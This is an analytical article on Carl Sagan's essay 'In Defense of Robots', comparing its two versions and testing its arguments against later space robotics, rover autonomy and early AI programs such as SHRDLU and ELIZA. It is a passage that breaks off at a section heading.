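# Carl Sagan's essay "In Praise of Robots", printed in Broca's Brain as "In Defense of Robots"

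## The two versions of the essay and its case for sending machines instead of people

"In Defense of Robots" is an essay by the American astronomer Carl Sagan (1934–1996) that forms chapter 20 of his book *Broca's Brain* (1979). Sagan argues that intelligent machines can take over much of space exploration and a good deal of dangerous or tedious work on Earth. He thought people resist this largely out of a prejudice similar to racism and sexism.

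In the 1970s Sagan was a working planetary scientist and a celebrity. The author's note in *The Cosmic Connection* (1973) lists a professorship at Cornell, the directorship of its Laboratory for Planetary Studies, and a NASA medal for work on Mars with Mariner 9, which in 1971 became the first spacecraft to orbit another planet. Sagan also belonged to the camera team for the landers of Viking, NASA's expedition of two orbiters and two stationary landers, which reached Mars in 1976 and tested the soil for microbes. A June 1979 review of *Broca's Brain* in The New York Review of Books ranked Sagan and Robert Jastrow as the two best-known American astronomers then writing for the public, and gave the robot chapter half a line.

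### One essay, two titles

*Natural History*, the magazine of the American Museum of Natural History, first published the essay in January 1975 as "In Praise of Robots". Computers and People (1975), a computing monthly, reprinted it that May with a credit line giving the original date. Geduld and Gottesman's (1978) anthology, *Robots Robots Robots*, also kept the magazine title. *Broca's Brain* changed it to "In Defense of Robots", which may be because the book already had a chapter called "In Praise of Science and Technology".

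The Viking landings took place between the two versions, but their results hardly affected the revision. The magazine version, as Computers and People reprinted it, describes landers that had not yet left Earth and lists their equipment as body parts: two cameras for eyes, a seismometer for an ear, a chemical analyzer for nose and taste buds, and one arm. The book cuts this description to a sentence and reports that the landers arrived. The remark that Viking is about as intelligent as a dragonfly was already in the essay in 1975, so it is a judgment of the lander's design rather than its performance on Mars.

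Sagan cut from the book version a closing warning that governments, armies and police could misuse intelligent machines. He also cut some material that bears directly on the choice between sending robots and sending astronauts.

### Smart men and dumb machines

The essay opens with unflattering claims about robots that Sagan had read in the press. According to these reports, Apollo 11 would have ended in disaster without a human to make the last adjustments before landing, a mobile robot on Mars could never choose rocks to send home as cleverly as astronauts could, and no machine could have repaired the sunshade of Skylab, the American space station of 1973–74, which lost its original shield during launch.

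Sagan replies that humans wrote all of these comparisons, which set "smart men and dumb machines" side by side. Apollo and Skylab together cost about $30 billion, but nobody had asked what sort of machines that money could have built. Anyone who concludes that humans are better before asking this has prejudged the matter.

This argument works well against the word "never", but less well against the Apollo 11 example, because there the press was reporting something that had happened. The automatic guidance was taking the lander toward a field of boulders, and Neil Armstrong took over and flew past it. A better machine would arguably have coped, but the press had not prejudged anything and was right about the machines of 1969. Sagan's own book contains some evidence for the press's side. In chapter 16 he complains that both Viking landers came down in two of the dullest places anyone could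 find on Mars, but a lander that cannot detect boulders needs a site without them. Sagan was right about what machines could become, though no Mars lander did something close to what Armstrong did until February 2021, when the craft carrying NASA's Perseverance rover compared camera images with a stored map on the way down and steered to a safe spot in rough terrain.

The example about rocks changed between the versions. In the magazine it concerned the Moon, from which Apollo crews had brought back 382 kilograms of samples, many of them picked out by eye. The Soviet Union's robotic Luna landers had returned about a third of a kilogram in all, taken from wherever they landed. In the book the robot is on Mars, where neither a rover nor an astronaut had worked. The change replaced a claim supported by evidence with a forecast, which is much easier to call a prejudice, though Sagan may only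 have been updating the passage.

Sagan could have answered the Skylab example by pointing out that much of what the sunshade protected was a cabin fit for people to live in, so the crew was partly repairing a problem caused by having people aboard.

### What a human body adds to the bill

Sagan's positive case for machines starts with what humans need. He describes a human being as a superb and compact walking computer, but one that needs food, air, water, waste recycling, entertainment and company, none of which a machine needs. People also value human lives too highly to send astronauts on very risky trips. Machines had already taken the first pictures of the far side of the Moon and made the first landings on the Moon, Venus and Mars, among other firsts. Sagan offers these as proof of ability on "simple missions", a fair description because none of them required the kind of judgment that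 the press examples were about.

Later spaceflights weakened Sagan's medical argument. Skylab's crews lost calcium and phosphorus from their bones, and Sagan inferred that weightlessness might incapacitate people on flights of six to nine months or longer, while the shortest interplanetary voyages take a year or two. The magazine version was firmer, calling the loss "spectacular" and saying people "will be" incapacitated. It also mentioned the obvious countermeasure, spinning the spacecraft to create a kind of artificial gravity, but dismissed it as inconvenient and costly. The book softens the prediction but omits the countermeasure. The Russian physician Valeri Polyakov spent 437 days in orbit in 1994–95 and could walk on return, and stays of six months later became routine, with daily exercise to slow the bone loss. Crews were not incapacitated at nine months, though the bone loss is real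 and radiation on the way to Mars is a further worry.

Another argument appears only in the magazine version, in Computers and People. Suppose we land a geologist on Mars and then find that we needed a biologist. The astronaut would have to earn a postgraduate degree remotely, whereas reprogramming a robot takes a few hours. The argument is clever, but it assumes that the robot already carries a biologist's instruments. The Viking landers did carry biology experiments, but the results were ambiguous, and new software could not give the landers new experiments. In chapter 18 of the book, Sagan looks to rovers and returned samples for the next step. The limits of reprogramming may be why the book omits the passage, though Sagan never says so.

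In both versions, Sagan writes that we do not *yet* feel strong ethical prohibitions against sending machines on one-way missions. Sagan does not develop this point, but there is a tension in it. Machines are easier to risk than astronauts because nobody minds losing them. If they become as intelligent as Sagan hoped, and if that intelligence ever came with something like an interest in surviving, they would lose part of that advantage.

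### What $30 billion would have bought

In the essay, Sagan asks what machines the $30 billion spent on Apollo and Skylab could have built, but he doesn't answer the question. In chapter 16 of the same book, he gives a rule of thumb that a crewed mission costs fifty to a hundred times as much as a comparable uncrewed one. If we treat Apollo and Skylab as a single mission, a comparable uncrewed mission would have cost $300 million to $600 million, and the $30 billion would have paid for fifty to a hundred of them.

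Viking cost roughly $1 billion in the money of the time, so the budget would have covered about thirty Vikings, or sixty landers with an orbiter for each. That is fewer than the rule of thumb suggests, but still a great deal of exploration. By Sagan's count, the United States had committed to just one major new planetary project in most of the 1970s, the two Voyager probes to Jupiter and Saturn.

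The rule looks weaker for individual missions. Apollo landed six crews and Skylab housed three. An even split of the cost gives about $3.3 billion per crew, so a comparable robot should cost $33 million to $67 million. NASA's 1960s Surveyor Moon landers cost about $67 million each, so the rule just about holds, ignoring inflation, if a Surveyor counts as comparable. But a Surveyor could only take pictures and test the soil where it stood, and it brought nothing back to Earth. One Viking lander with its orbiter cost about $500 million, so an Apollo landing was only six or seven times as expensive.

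For Mars, by contrast, Sagan estimated that a crewed expedition would cost $100 billion to $200 billion, or 100 to 200 times as much as Viking. The ratio of crewed to robotic costs therefore runs from under ten to 200, depending on which missions count as "comparable", and that is the point in dispute. The rule of thumb gives decent support for sending robots to Mars and much weaker support for sending them to the Moon.

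The question also has a political problem. Congress paid for Apollo to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, and nobody was offering $30 billion for robots. Sagan knew this, and in Chapter 16 he recounts a senator's explanation that planetary missions kept losing out because the public, despite loving *Star Wars*, did not write to Congress in support of them.

The same chapter is less critical of sending astronauts than the essay is. Sagan prefers machines "for scientific exploration alone", but grants that there may be social, political, cultural or historical reasons to send people. He proposes a crewed trip to a passing asteroid, partly as practice for using resources in space and partly because it would be fun, since an astronaut there could jump about ten kilometers high. He objected to the price of the grander schemes, and says he had spent years fighting for missions that cost less than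 one percent as much.

### "Speciesism"

Sagan calls the attitude behind the press stories "speciesism", the belief that no beings are as fine, capable or reliable as humans. He presents it as a malady that nobody had yet named, but the British psychologist Richard Ryder had coined the word in 1970, in a leaflet against experiments on animals. The philosopher Peter Singer made it famous with *Animal Liberation* in 1975, some months after Sagan's essay appeared in a magazine. Sagan still presented the word as new in the 1979 book.

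Ryder and Singer use "speciesism" for the moral fault of giving less weight to a creature's suffering because it is not human. Whether the animal is clever or reliable does not matter. Sagan uses the word for a mistake about ability, which a good enough test could expose. A machine that feels nothing has no claim under Singer's standard, but people could still underrate it, which is the prejudice Sagan means. The comparison with racism and sexism blurs this difference because it implies moral blame that a wrong guess about a rover's skill does not deserve.

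Later uses of "speciesism" for machines have tended to carry its moral sense. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recounts an argument in which Larry Page, a founder of Google, called Elon Musk a speciesist for favoring humans over possible digital minds. Sagan's essay makes no such claim about whose future counts.

Even if the charge of prejudice is correct, it does not show that machines would have done better than astronauts in a fair comparison. Sagan asks what $30 billion of machines could have done, but any confident answer, including "as much as the astronauts did", would also have been a conclusion reached before the evidence was available.

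### Astronauts in a fairer comparison

Decades of experience with capable robots have since allowed a better comparison, and some of the strongest support for sending astronauts comes from people who work with rovers. Steven Squyres, the chief scientist for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, wrote in *Roving Mars* (2005) that a person on Mars could do in under a minute most of what a rover does in a perfect day. Opportunity took fourteen years to cover about 45 kilometers, while the last Apollo crew drove about 36 kilometers in three days.

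In 1975 Sagan had already defended the slow pace of rovers, arguing that a few feet an hour is respectable because a rover lasts so long. Opportunity's fourteen years on Mars support his argument well. But a long life makes up for slow driving better than it makes up for missing equipment, since a rover without the tools to drill deep or dig a trench can never do either.

The British planetary scientist Ian Crawford argued in a 2012 article, "Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency", that Apollo had produced more published science than the robotic missions to the Moon and Mars, mostly because of the quantity and variety of its samples. Apollo also cost far more, but Crawford responds that governments did not fund it for the sake of science, so the whole cost should not be counted against its science. Crawford and Sagan both accept that machines give more science per dollar when science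 is a mission's only purpose, but they differ on how often that will be the case.

Repair has been the hardest case for robots. Between 1993 and 2009, five Space Shuttle crews serviced the Hubble Space Telescope, and the first corrected the blurred images caused by a misshapen mirror. After the loss of the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, NASA considered sending a robot for the last visit. A panel of the US National Academies concluded in 2004 that a robot was unlikely to be ready in time, and astronauts did the job. This is about as close as anyone has come to repeating the Skylab example with modern machines, and the outcome supports the position the press took in the 1970s. But engineers have also learned to avoid the need for repair crews. The James Webb Space Telescope unfolded itself in 2022 at a distance no crew could reach.

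By 2025 the argument over sending robots or people had turned to Martian rocks, the example Sagan put into the book. The Perseverance rover had been choosing and sealing samples for a later mission to collect, work that the press had once said no robot could do as well as an astronaut. In May 2025 the White House proposed canceling that later mission, Mars Sample Return, because it was far over budget, and argued that human expeditions to Mars would achieve its goals. In January 2026 Congress restored most of NASA's threatened science funding but declined to continue the sample-return program in its existing form. China, by contrast, was planning its own robotic sample return, with a launch around 2028.

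## How a distant robot should share decisions with people on Earth

Sagan sorts robots by where their decisions are made. A self-controlled robot, which engineers today would call autonomous, has its intelligence on board. A remotely controlled robot relies on intelligence located elsewhere and works only while it stays in close contact with that intelligence. Sagan thought a mix of the two would be most efficient for the near future, with the robot handling routine cases itself and asking a person what to do when it recognizes a case beyond its abilities.

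This is a sensible way to use scarce human attention, but the machine can only ask for help with problems it detects. If its sensors miss a hazard, it will treat the situation as routine and continue. Sagan doesn't discuss this limitation.

The essay illustrates both kinds of control with machines for the ocean floor. The mostly self-controlled machine crawls or swims along the bottom, analyzes the minerals it finds, and marks good deposits with a radio beacon to guide larger mining machines to them. The remotely controlled machine repeats every movement of an operator in a wired suit. The operator is in Manila, and the machine is in the Mindanao Deep, a trench off the Philippines. When the operator's head turns left, the machine's cameras turn left, and a hemispherical screen shows the operator the view.

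Sagan links the deep-sea robot to Manila by radio, which wouldn't work, because any radio signal that can carry television is absorbed by seawater within a few meters. Real robots of this kind are connected by cable. But the basic idea is sound, since Manila is less than a thousand kilometers from the trench and a signal could go there and back in about a hundredth of a second.

### Forty minutes for an answer

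The wired suit is useless on Mars because signals take too long to arrive. Sagan puts the planet 20 light-minutes away, so a rover that asks about a steep slope gets its answer 40 minutes later. He imagines the reply as "For heaven's sake, stand dead still", but a simple machine that kept rolling would already be at the bottom of a gully when it arrived.

Sagan's rule is that a Mars rover should make urgent decisions itself and refer to Earth only those that can wait. The rover has sensors for slope and roughness, which were cheap enough in the 1970s to appear in children's toys. When they detect a steep slope or a large boulder, the rover stops without consulting anyone. It can then send Earth a query with a picture of the terrain and wait for instructions, or back off and set out in a safer direction.

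Sagan also says that if every decision had to go through a person on Earth, a rover would cover only a few feet an hour. That is about right. If it moved one meter per exchange and each exchange took 40 minutes, it would cover 1.5 meters (five feet) an hour, or about 13 kilometers a year if the rover and its controllers worked without stopping.

By contrast, NASA's *Machine Intelligence and Robotics* (1980), the report of a study group that Sagan chaired, describes a rover that would cover about 1,000 kilometers in two years, or 57 meters an hour, day and night. With the same 40-minute exchanges, it would have to choose 38 meters of its route on its own during each one. The report gives the round-trip delay as nine to forty minutes, so Sagan's "typical" case is the worst one. But even with a nine-minute delay, the one-meter rover would travel less than seven meters an hour.

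Sagan defends this pace as "perfectly respectable", yet in chapter 16 of the same book he asks for rovers that cross hundreds or thousands of kilometers and reach their own horizon every day. On level Martian ground, a camera two meters up has a horizon about 3.7 kilometers away. At the pace Sagan defends, a rover would need more than three months to get there, and 76 years to cover 1,000 kilometers. The slow figure applies only when people make every decision, so the two passages don't strictly contradict each other. But if that pace were good enough, Mars would provide little reason to build the intelligent machines Sagan was arguing for.

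For planets farther out, Sagan suggests moving the operators closer. From a small moon of Jupiter, outside the planet's radiation belts, they could steer a craft floating in the clouds with a delay of a few seconds. No known moon quite fits. The small ones near Jupiter orbit inside the belts, and the small ones outside are more than twenty light-seconds away. Callisto comes closest, but it is nearly as big as Mercury, and a signal would take about 13 seconds to go to the craft and back. The idea also brings back the cost of sending a crew, which the robots were supposed to avoid.

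### What Viking's computers did alone

The Viking landers had to control themselves for at least a few minutes because their descent through the atmosphere took less time than a radio signal needed to reach Earth. Each lander had to monitor and adjust its own angle of attack (its tilt against the oncoming air), drag, parachute opening and braking rockets, as the NASA Study Group describes, and both did so successfully.

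After landing, the computers mostly worked through stored instructions. They could run an experiment on schedule but could not decide from a picture that a rock was worth a closer look. People handled unforeseen problems. Shortly after Viking 1 landed, its sampling arm jammed. Engineers reproduced the fault on Earth, traced it to a locking pin that had failed to drop out, and sent commands to extend the arm farther, which made the pin fall out. Sagan's mix of machine and human decisions worked well here, but human mistakes can also make it fail. In 1982 controllers sent Viking 1 a faulty update that overwrote the instructions for pointing its antenna, and they never regained contact.

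Viking also shows that planning on Earth caused more delay than the speed of light. According to the NASA Study Group, controllers had to define major changes about 16 days before the lander carried them out, though they could make minor ones up to 12 hours before sending a command. Sixteen days is 576 times as long as Sagan's 40-minute exchange. At times, several hundred people worked on planning, monitoring and analysis. Letting the lander decide more would have saved much more time in the control room than on the radio link.

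### STAR, the computer that could repair itself

A spacecraft on its way to the outer planets also has to handle its own breakdowns. Sagan wanted it to carry a computer that could tell when it was "sick" and then fix or replace the failed part. His example is STAR, the self-testing and repairing computer, which relied on redundancy. Sagan compares this to our having two lungs and two kidneys, though a computer can duplicate more of its parts than a person, who has only one heart and one head.

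STAR was further along than Sagan's phrase "on the threshold of development" suggests. Algirdas Avižienis and other engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had begun work on it in the 1960s and had a laboratory model running by about 1970. Each unit had an unpowered spare. Error-detecting codes flagged a wrong result, and the computer repeated the step in case the fault was temporary. If the error came back, a supervising unit cut the power to the faulty part and switched on the spare. The supervisor was the obvious weak point, so three copies of it ran at once and voted, with more held as spares.

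STAR never flew because NASA abandoned the mission it was meant for, a "Grand Tour" of the outer planets, in the early 1970s over its cost. The two Voyager probes went instead, with duplicate computers and a simpler set of rules for emergencies. In April 1978 controllers forgot to send Voyager 2 a command for a week. Following one of these rules, its computer treated the silence as a sign of a broken receiver and switched to the backup. The backup had a fault, but the main receiver failed soon after controllers switched back to it, so Voyager 2 has used the faulty backup ever since.

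Sagan was right that distant spacecraft would need to look after themselves, but he underestimated how much people could do by radio. In late 2023, a failed memory chip caused Voyager 1 to send unreadable data. Engineers identified the chip and moved the affected code to other parts of the memory, although each exchange with the probe took about 45 hours. Voyager 1 was sending usable data again by the following spring.

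### The NASA Study Group

Sagan had a chance to press these ideas on NASA directly as chairman of the Study Group, which Ewald Heer of JPL organized at the request of NASA headquarters. The computer scientist Raj Reddy was vice chairman, and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, was a member. The group put in about 2,500 man-hours between June 1977 and December 1978, a little over one person's working year, and NASA published the results in March 1980.

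The report places NASA 5 to 15 years behind the leading edge in computer science. It calls Viking a brilliant success but describes its use of robotics as "rudimentary". NASA centers still used punched cards, and a 40-member NASA advisory committee on space technology had no computer scientists. Flight computers typically held 16,000 or 21,000 words of memory when million-byte memories were routine on the ground. The Voyager team had to give up a very large number of targets at Jupiter because of limited memory.

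This is decent evidence that the technology could have done more, but it is not independent support for the essay. Sagan had published the argument before chairing the panel, and many of the other members were researchers in the fields that the report recommended NASA fund, starting at no less than $10 million a year. NASA also had better reasons for caution than the report acknowledges. Mission planners chose computers five to seven years before launch and wanted ones that had already survived in space. They still choose computers this way. Perseverance, launched in 2020, has a main computer built around a radiation-resistant version of a 1997 chip.

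The report's most useful technical idea is to divide a rover's decisions by distance. The rover should react almost instantly when it tips, steer around small rocks meter by meter, and notice larger obstacles two to five meters ahead. It should detect impassable barriers 5 to 100 meters away, look for easy routes up to a kilometer ahead, and keep a destination many kilometers away in view. This improves on Sagan's rule, which covers only what is right in front of the wheels. The report warns that a rover with only a short-range laser sensor would probably end up eventually in a dead end it could not back out of.

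The report's forecasts have held up less well. It cites a JPL estimate that machine intelligence could save NASA $1.5 billion a year by 2000, but warns that the true figure might be several times higher or lower. It also projects that the cost of a typical mission operation would fall by a factor of 100 to 1,000 by the same year, which is hard to check because a "typical mission operation" is not a fixed unit. One of its planning models includes a lunar base in 1998, and its authors thought robots would largely replace crewed missions. By the end of 2000 there was no lunar base, the only rover to have driven on Mars had covered about 100 meters, and a crew had just moved into the International Space Station.

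### What later spacecraft decided for themselves

That rover, Sojourner, followed Sagan's rule closely. In 1997 its drivers studied pictures from the lander and picked points for it to reach. Along the way, the rover used cameras and laser stripes to detect rocks and drop-offs, turned away from them, and stopped if it tilted too far. Sagan had died in December 1996, and NASA named the lander the Carl Sagan Memorial Station.

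In May 1999 NASA's Deep Space 1 probe tested a broader kind of autonomy. Controllers gave a program called Remote Agent goals instead of step-by-step commands, and it made its own plan, carried it out, and worked around faults that engineers had simulated. A bug that had never appeared in ground tests halted the first run, and people had to step in before a second, shorter run met the remaining goals. The test therefore supported Sagan's preference for a mix of robot and human control as much as it supported autonomy.

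Rovers next began choosing rocks, which the press had thought no robot could do well. NASA tried software for this on the rover Opportunity and put it into regular use on Curiosity in 2016. The software picks targets in new pictures before people on Earth have seen them. Curiosity's team reported in 2017 that, with the software guiding it, the rover's laser had hit the kind of rock they wanted more than 93 percent of the time, compared with an expected 24 percent if fired blindly. People still decided in advance what kind of rock to look for.

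### Perseverance and three feet an hour

On October 11, 2026, Perseverance broke Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world, NASA (2026) announced the next day. Its odometer stood at 45.22 kilometers, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). It had driven more than 90 percent of that distance with AutoNav, its onboard system for finding a way around obstacles, while Spirit and Opportunity had used an earlier version for only about 5 percent of theirs. Those rovers often drove very slowly near rocks and ledges, as IFLScience notes, whereas Perseverance can work out its path while moving.

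Perseverance's longest drive in one day, on June 19, 2025, was 411.7 meters in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025). During an earlier three-day plan, the rover drove 509.75 meters without any help from Earth. That drive would have taken two weeks if the rover had moved only one meter per exchange with Earth.

The average over the whole mission looks very different.

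| Rover | Distance | Average per hour, day and night |
|---|---|---|
| One meter per 40-minute exchange | 13 km in a year | 1.5 m |
| The Study Group's rover | 1,000 km in 2 years | 57 m |
| Opportunity | 45 km in 14 years | 0.4 m |
| Perseverance, to October 11, 2026 | 45.22 km in 5.6 years | 0.9 m |

Perseverance has averaged three feet an hour, about the pace Sagan expected from a rover with no freedom to decide anything. It spends most of its time parked while it studies rocks, drills samples, recharges or waits out the night. Driving nonstop at the speed of its record day, it could have covered the whole 45 kilometers in about 20 days. Self-driving has still helped by leaving more time for science, but the Study Group's 1,000-kilometer rover remains a long way off. Perseverance would need about 125 years to go that far at its average pace, and even if it matched its record distance every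 day for two years, it would get less than a third of the way.

AutoNav also shows a limit of Sagan's rule, because a rover cannot request help with ground that its software classes as easy. AutoNav is very good at detecting large rocks and steep slopes, but NASA explains that it does not detect sand by itself, so planners on Earth mark sandy areas as keep-out zones. Sand can be flat and smooth, and a slope or roughness sensor would classify it as safe. In 2009 Spirit broke through a crust into soft sand and never got out.

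### A generative AI model plans the route

For 28 years, human drivers on Earth had planned rover routes by placing waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart, where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. In December 2025, JPL had Claude, a generative AI model made by Anthropic, place the waypoints for two drives instead. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model used images and slope data from orbit to identify bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then planned a continuous path. Perseverance drove 210 meters on December 8 and 246 meters on December 10.

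Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the procedure in more detail. JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-meter segments, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. Engineers then ran the plan through their usual simulation, which checks more than 500,000 variables, before sending it to Mars.

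JPL's statement that the route was made without the input of human route planners is true only of the draft. Anthropic reports that JPL's drivers reviewed the draft and made minor changes. They adjusted the route at one narrow corridor because pictures taken from the ground, which the model had not been given, showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly. The engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time. That is plausible, but both accounts come from partners in the project, and neither compares the model's routes with routes people drew for the same terrain.

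The model ran on Earth, so these drives did not make Perseverance any more self-controlled. AutoNav still handled the obstacles between waypoints. The arrangement fits Sagan's definition of remote control better than human drivers did, because his definition has the robot communicating with a "central computer" elsewhere. Using the model does not reduce the 40-minute communication delay, but it could shorten the hours of planning before each command.

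## The programs Sagan offered as evidence that machines can think

Sagan hoped that machines would eventually do much more than stop a rover at a steep slope, which takes no thought. As evidence that such machines were coming, he describes a handful of programs that could answer questions, play games or talk to a patient. He introduces them by asking whether a machine can hold a discussion in which each question depends on the previous answer, an ability he considers characteristically human. This standard is easy to meet, because nearly every program chooses its next step based on the last result. The essay's other standard, from the English mathematician Alan Turing, is much harder to meet.

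### A conversation that Turing made up

According to Sagan, Turing would have believed in machine intelligence if he could exchange typed messages with a machine and not be able to tell that it wasn't human. In the version Turing published in 1950, the interrogator questions a human and a machine and has to say which is which. Sagan quotes a sample conversation that Turing imagined, in which the witness answers as the author of Shakespeare's sonnet about a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The witness replies that it wouldn't scan, and rejects "a winter's day" because nobody wants to be compared to one.

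Turing invented this exchange in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet out of its own thoughts and feelings. Turing answered that examiners use follow-up questions to tell whether a student understands something or has learned it by rote, so a machine that handled them well should get the same credit. Sagan admits that nobody had built such a machine, but adds that he isn't sure how many humans would pass. The dialogue therefore sets a standard for the real programs in the essay, and none of them comes close to meeting it.

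### Blocks on a screen

Sagan's best example is SHRDLU (the essay doesn't name it), a program Terry Winograd wrote at MIT around 1970. The user typed questions and commands about a set of toy blocks. In the dialogue Sagan quotes, the program counts blocks, compares their widths, and replies that the word "steeple" isn't in its vocabulary. The user then defines the word, and the program builds a steeple.

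SHRDLU split each sentence into its grammatical parts, checking as it went which reading made sense for the blocks it had. It then turned the sentence into a small program. For a question, the program searched a complete list of the blocks with their sizes, colors and positions. For a command, the program worked backward from the goal. For example, to put one block on another it needed a free space, and to lift a block it first had to clear away anything on top.

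SHRDLU also recorded each action and its goal. When the user asks why it cleared off a cube, it looks one level up in this record and answers that it did so to put the cube on another one. In Winograd's full dialogue, the user keeps asking why until the program reaches the top of the record and replies that the user asked it to.

This is a decent answer to Sagan's question about thinking through a new problem, because SHRDLU could plan for arrangements of blocks that Winograd had never set up. But Sagan also writes that the machine reaches out its mechanical hand and moves the cubes, when the arm and the blocks were only drawings on a screen. That is a serious mistake in an essay about robots, because a real arm has to find the block with a camera and grip it without knocking over the stack, whereas SHRDLU always had the exact position of every object.

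Sagan concedes that the program worked in "a very limited universe of discourse", but he treats this as an early stage that more funding would overcome. The method depended on that limit, because Winograd had to write out by hand what each word meant in terms of blocks. "Pick up" has only one meaning in a world of blocks, but people also pick up languages, passengers and colds, and nobody could list all the facts needed to tell these meanings apart. The program also needed complete knowledge of its surroundings, which a rover on Mars never has.

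Winograd's program, SHRDLU, was fragile even when the conversation was about its blocks. He recalled in a 1991 interview that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line, and that a question outside it had only some chance of getting an answer. By the mid-1980s he had abandoned the approach and was writing against it.

### Where ELIZA's "perceptive" reply came from

Sagan's next example is ELIZA, a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, that imitated a psychotherapist. In the transcript he quotes, a young woman tells the program that her boyfriend made her come here, and later talks about her father. When prompted for what else her father brings to mind, she answers "bullies". The program responds with a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come. Sagan calls this reply astonishing and almost calls it perceptive.

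Weizenbaum printed the whole script as an appendix to his 1966 paper *ELIZA*. The reply drew on a line the woman had typed much earlier in the conversation: "Well, my boyfriend made me come here."

1. ELIZA dropped "Well", because it discards anything before a comma that contains no keyword.
2. It found the keyword "my" and swapped the pronouns, which gave "your boyfriend made you come here". It printed this as its immediate reply.
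3. The script gives "my" a second function. ELIZA picked one of four stock openings at random, in this case "Does that have anything to do with the fact that", attached it to the same words and stored the result.
4. "Bullies" contained no keyword. In that situation ELIZA can print the oldest sentence in its store, and it did.

So ELIZA made no connection between bullies and the boyfriend. If the woman had typed "umbrellas" instead, the same rule would have produced the same reply. When she mentioned her family, ELIZA used the script's four stock responses to a sentence about "my" mother or father, in the order listed.

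Sagan grants that the reply was preprogrammed but says that human therapists' responses are too. However, a therapist who heard "bullies" would respond to what the word means, even if training is a kind of programming. Sagan also grants that he picked a striking transcript. A blog history of computer games, in a series that ends with *Eliza, Part 3*, discusses a less flattering transcript from 1977, made with a simplified version of the program. When the user says that computers don't have eyes, the program replies "Are you sure?" because it found the letters "yes" inside "eyes".

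ELIZA would have failed on Turing's first question about the sonnet. Under the rules of the 1966 script, it would have asked why the interrogator was concerned over "my sonnet which reads shall you compare thee to a summer's day". Weizenbaum had published the details to dispel the program's magic, which he thought would disappear once people saw how it worked.

### Checkers and chess

Sagan's claim that some computers can play world-class checkers was premature. The best-known program, by Arthur Samuel of IBM, won a game against a strong American player in 1962, but in 1966 it lost all eight games it played against two contenders for the world title. The first program to hold that title was Chinook, from the University of Alberta, in 1994.

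Sagan seems to have understated what computers had achieved in chess. He writes that a computer had recently done well enough to enter the Minnesota State Chess Open but did not win. According to chess histories, Northwestern University's program Chess 4.5 won the Minnesota Open in February 1977. Sagan may have meant a different event, but in that case his book left out a better example. He also suggests that this was perhaps the first time a non-human had entered a major sporting event, but MIT's Mac Hack had played in Massachusetts chess tournaments ten years earlier.

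The larger problem is that Sagan infers too much from chess. He writes that the game takes strategy, foresight and an ability to learn from experience, and that these are excellent qualities in explorers as well as in anyone who watches the baby or walks the dog. People may need those qualities to play chess, but Chess 4.5 got most of its strength from checking enormous numbers of positions before each move, which would not help it watch a baby or walk a dog. Sagan conceded that the ten best players had nothing to fear from any existing computer, and this remained true until the 1990s. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a 1997 match.

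Sagan concludes from these examples that a major effort over the next decade could produce much more sophisticated programs. The US Defense Department made such an effort from 1983, spending about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative, and Japan also ran a large project. These projects produced some useful specialized systems, but none that could have discussed a sonnet. The programs that can do so today learned from huge amounts of text and derive very little from SHRDLU or ELIZA. Sagan was right that machines would become much more capable, but his examples were not good evidence for it.

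### A few dollars a session

Sagan imagines a network of computer terminals, "something like arrays of large telephone booths", where anyone could talk to an attentive, tested and largely nondirective computer therapist for a few dollars. His reasons are that more and more people seem to need counseling and that many users can now share one computer. He adds that ensuring confidentiality is one of several important problems still to be solved.

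The 1975 magazine version was more cautious. Weizenbaum quotes it in a footnote to the introduction of his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which Computers and People (1976) reprinted in April. In the quoted passage, Sagan says that no such program is adequate for psychiatric use today, then jokes that the same is true of some human therapists. The 1979 text replaces this admission with the remark about preprogrammed therapists. The description of the booths is almost unchanged, except that "I can imagine" has become "I can even imagine".

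Weizenbaum had quoted the passage as an example of what alarmed him. The 1979 essay still credits him with developing a "machine psychiatrist" but does not mention that he had spent part of a book arguing against the idea.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum was mainly answering the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues, and only secondarily Sagan. Colby's group had proposed a computer system that could handle several hundred patients an hour. They described a therapist as an information processor with a set of decision rules. In the introduction that Computers and People reprinted, Weizenbaum replies that nobody can help another person with emotional problems without taking part in that person's experience of them, largely through empathy. He also makes the broader claim that there are some tasks computers ought not to do, even if they could imitate people in every respect.

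The first claim is partly about results, so a trial could count against it if patients got better anyway, but no trial could refute the second. Weizenbaum still needs a reason for including therapy among the forbidden tasks, and his main reason is that it requires empathy. If people recover without empathy, he has to fall back on the view that a person in distress deserves to be understood by someone, even when a machine would work as well. That view is respectable but easier to hold where human therapists are available. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* that estimates suggest fewer than half of adults with a mental illness get any treatment, even in rich countries.

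Weizenbaum also worried about what ELIZA did to its users. His secretary had watched him write the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". *Eliza, Part 3* argues that she knew what ELIZA was and was playing along with a fiction, as readers of novels do. This seems more plausible, since people also like to be alone when they write a diary.

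Another of Weizenbaum's stories matters more for Sagan's booths. When he suggested saving everyone's conversations overnight so that he could examine them, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. Whatever they believed about ELIZA, the machine's owner could read everything they confided to it.

### Programs that pass Turing's test

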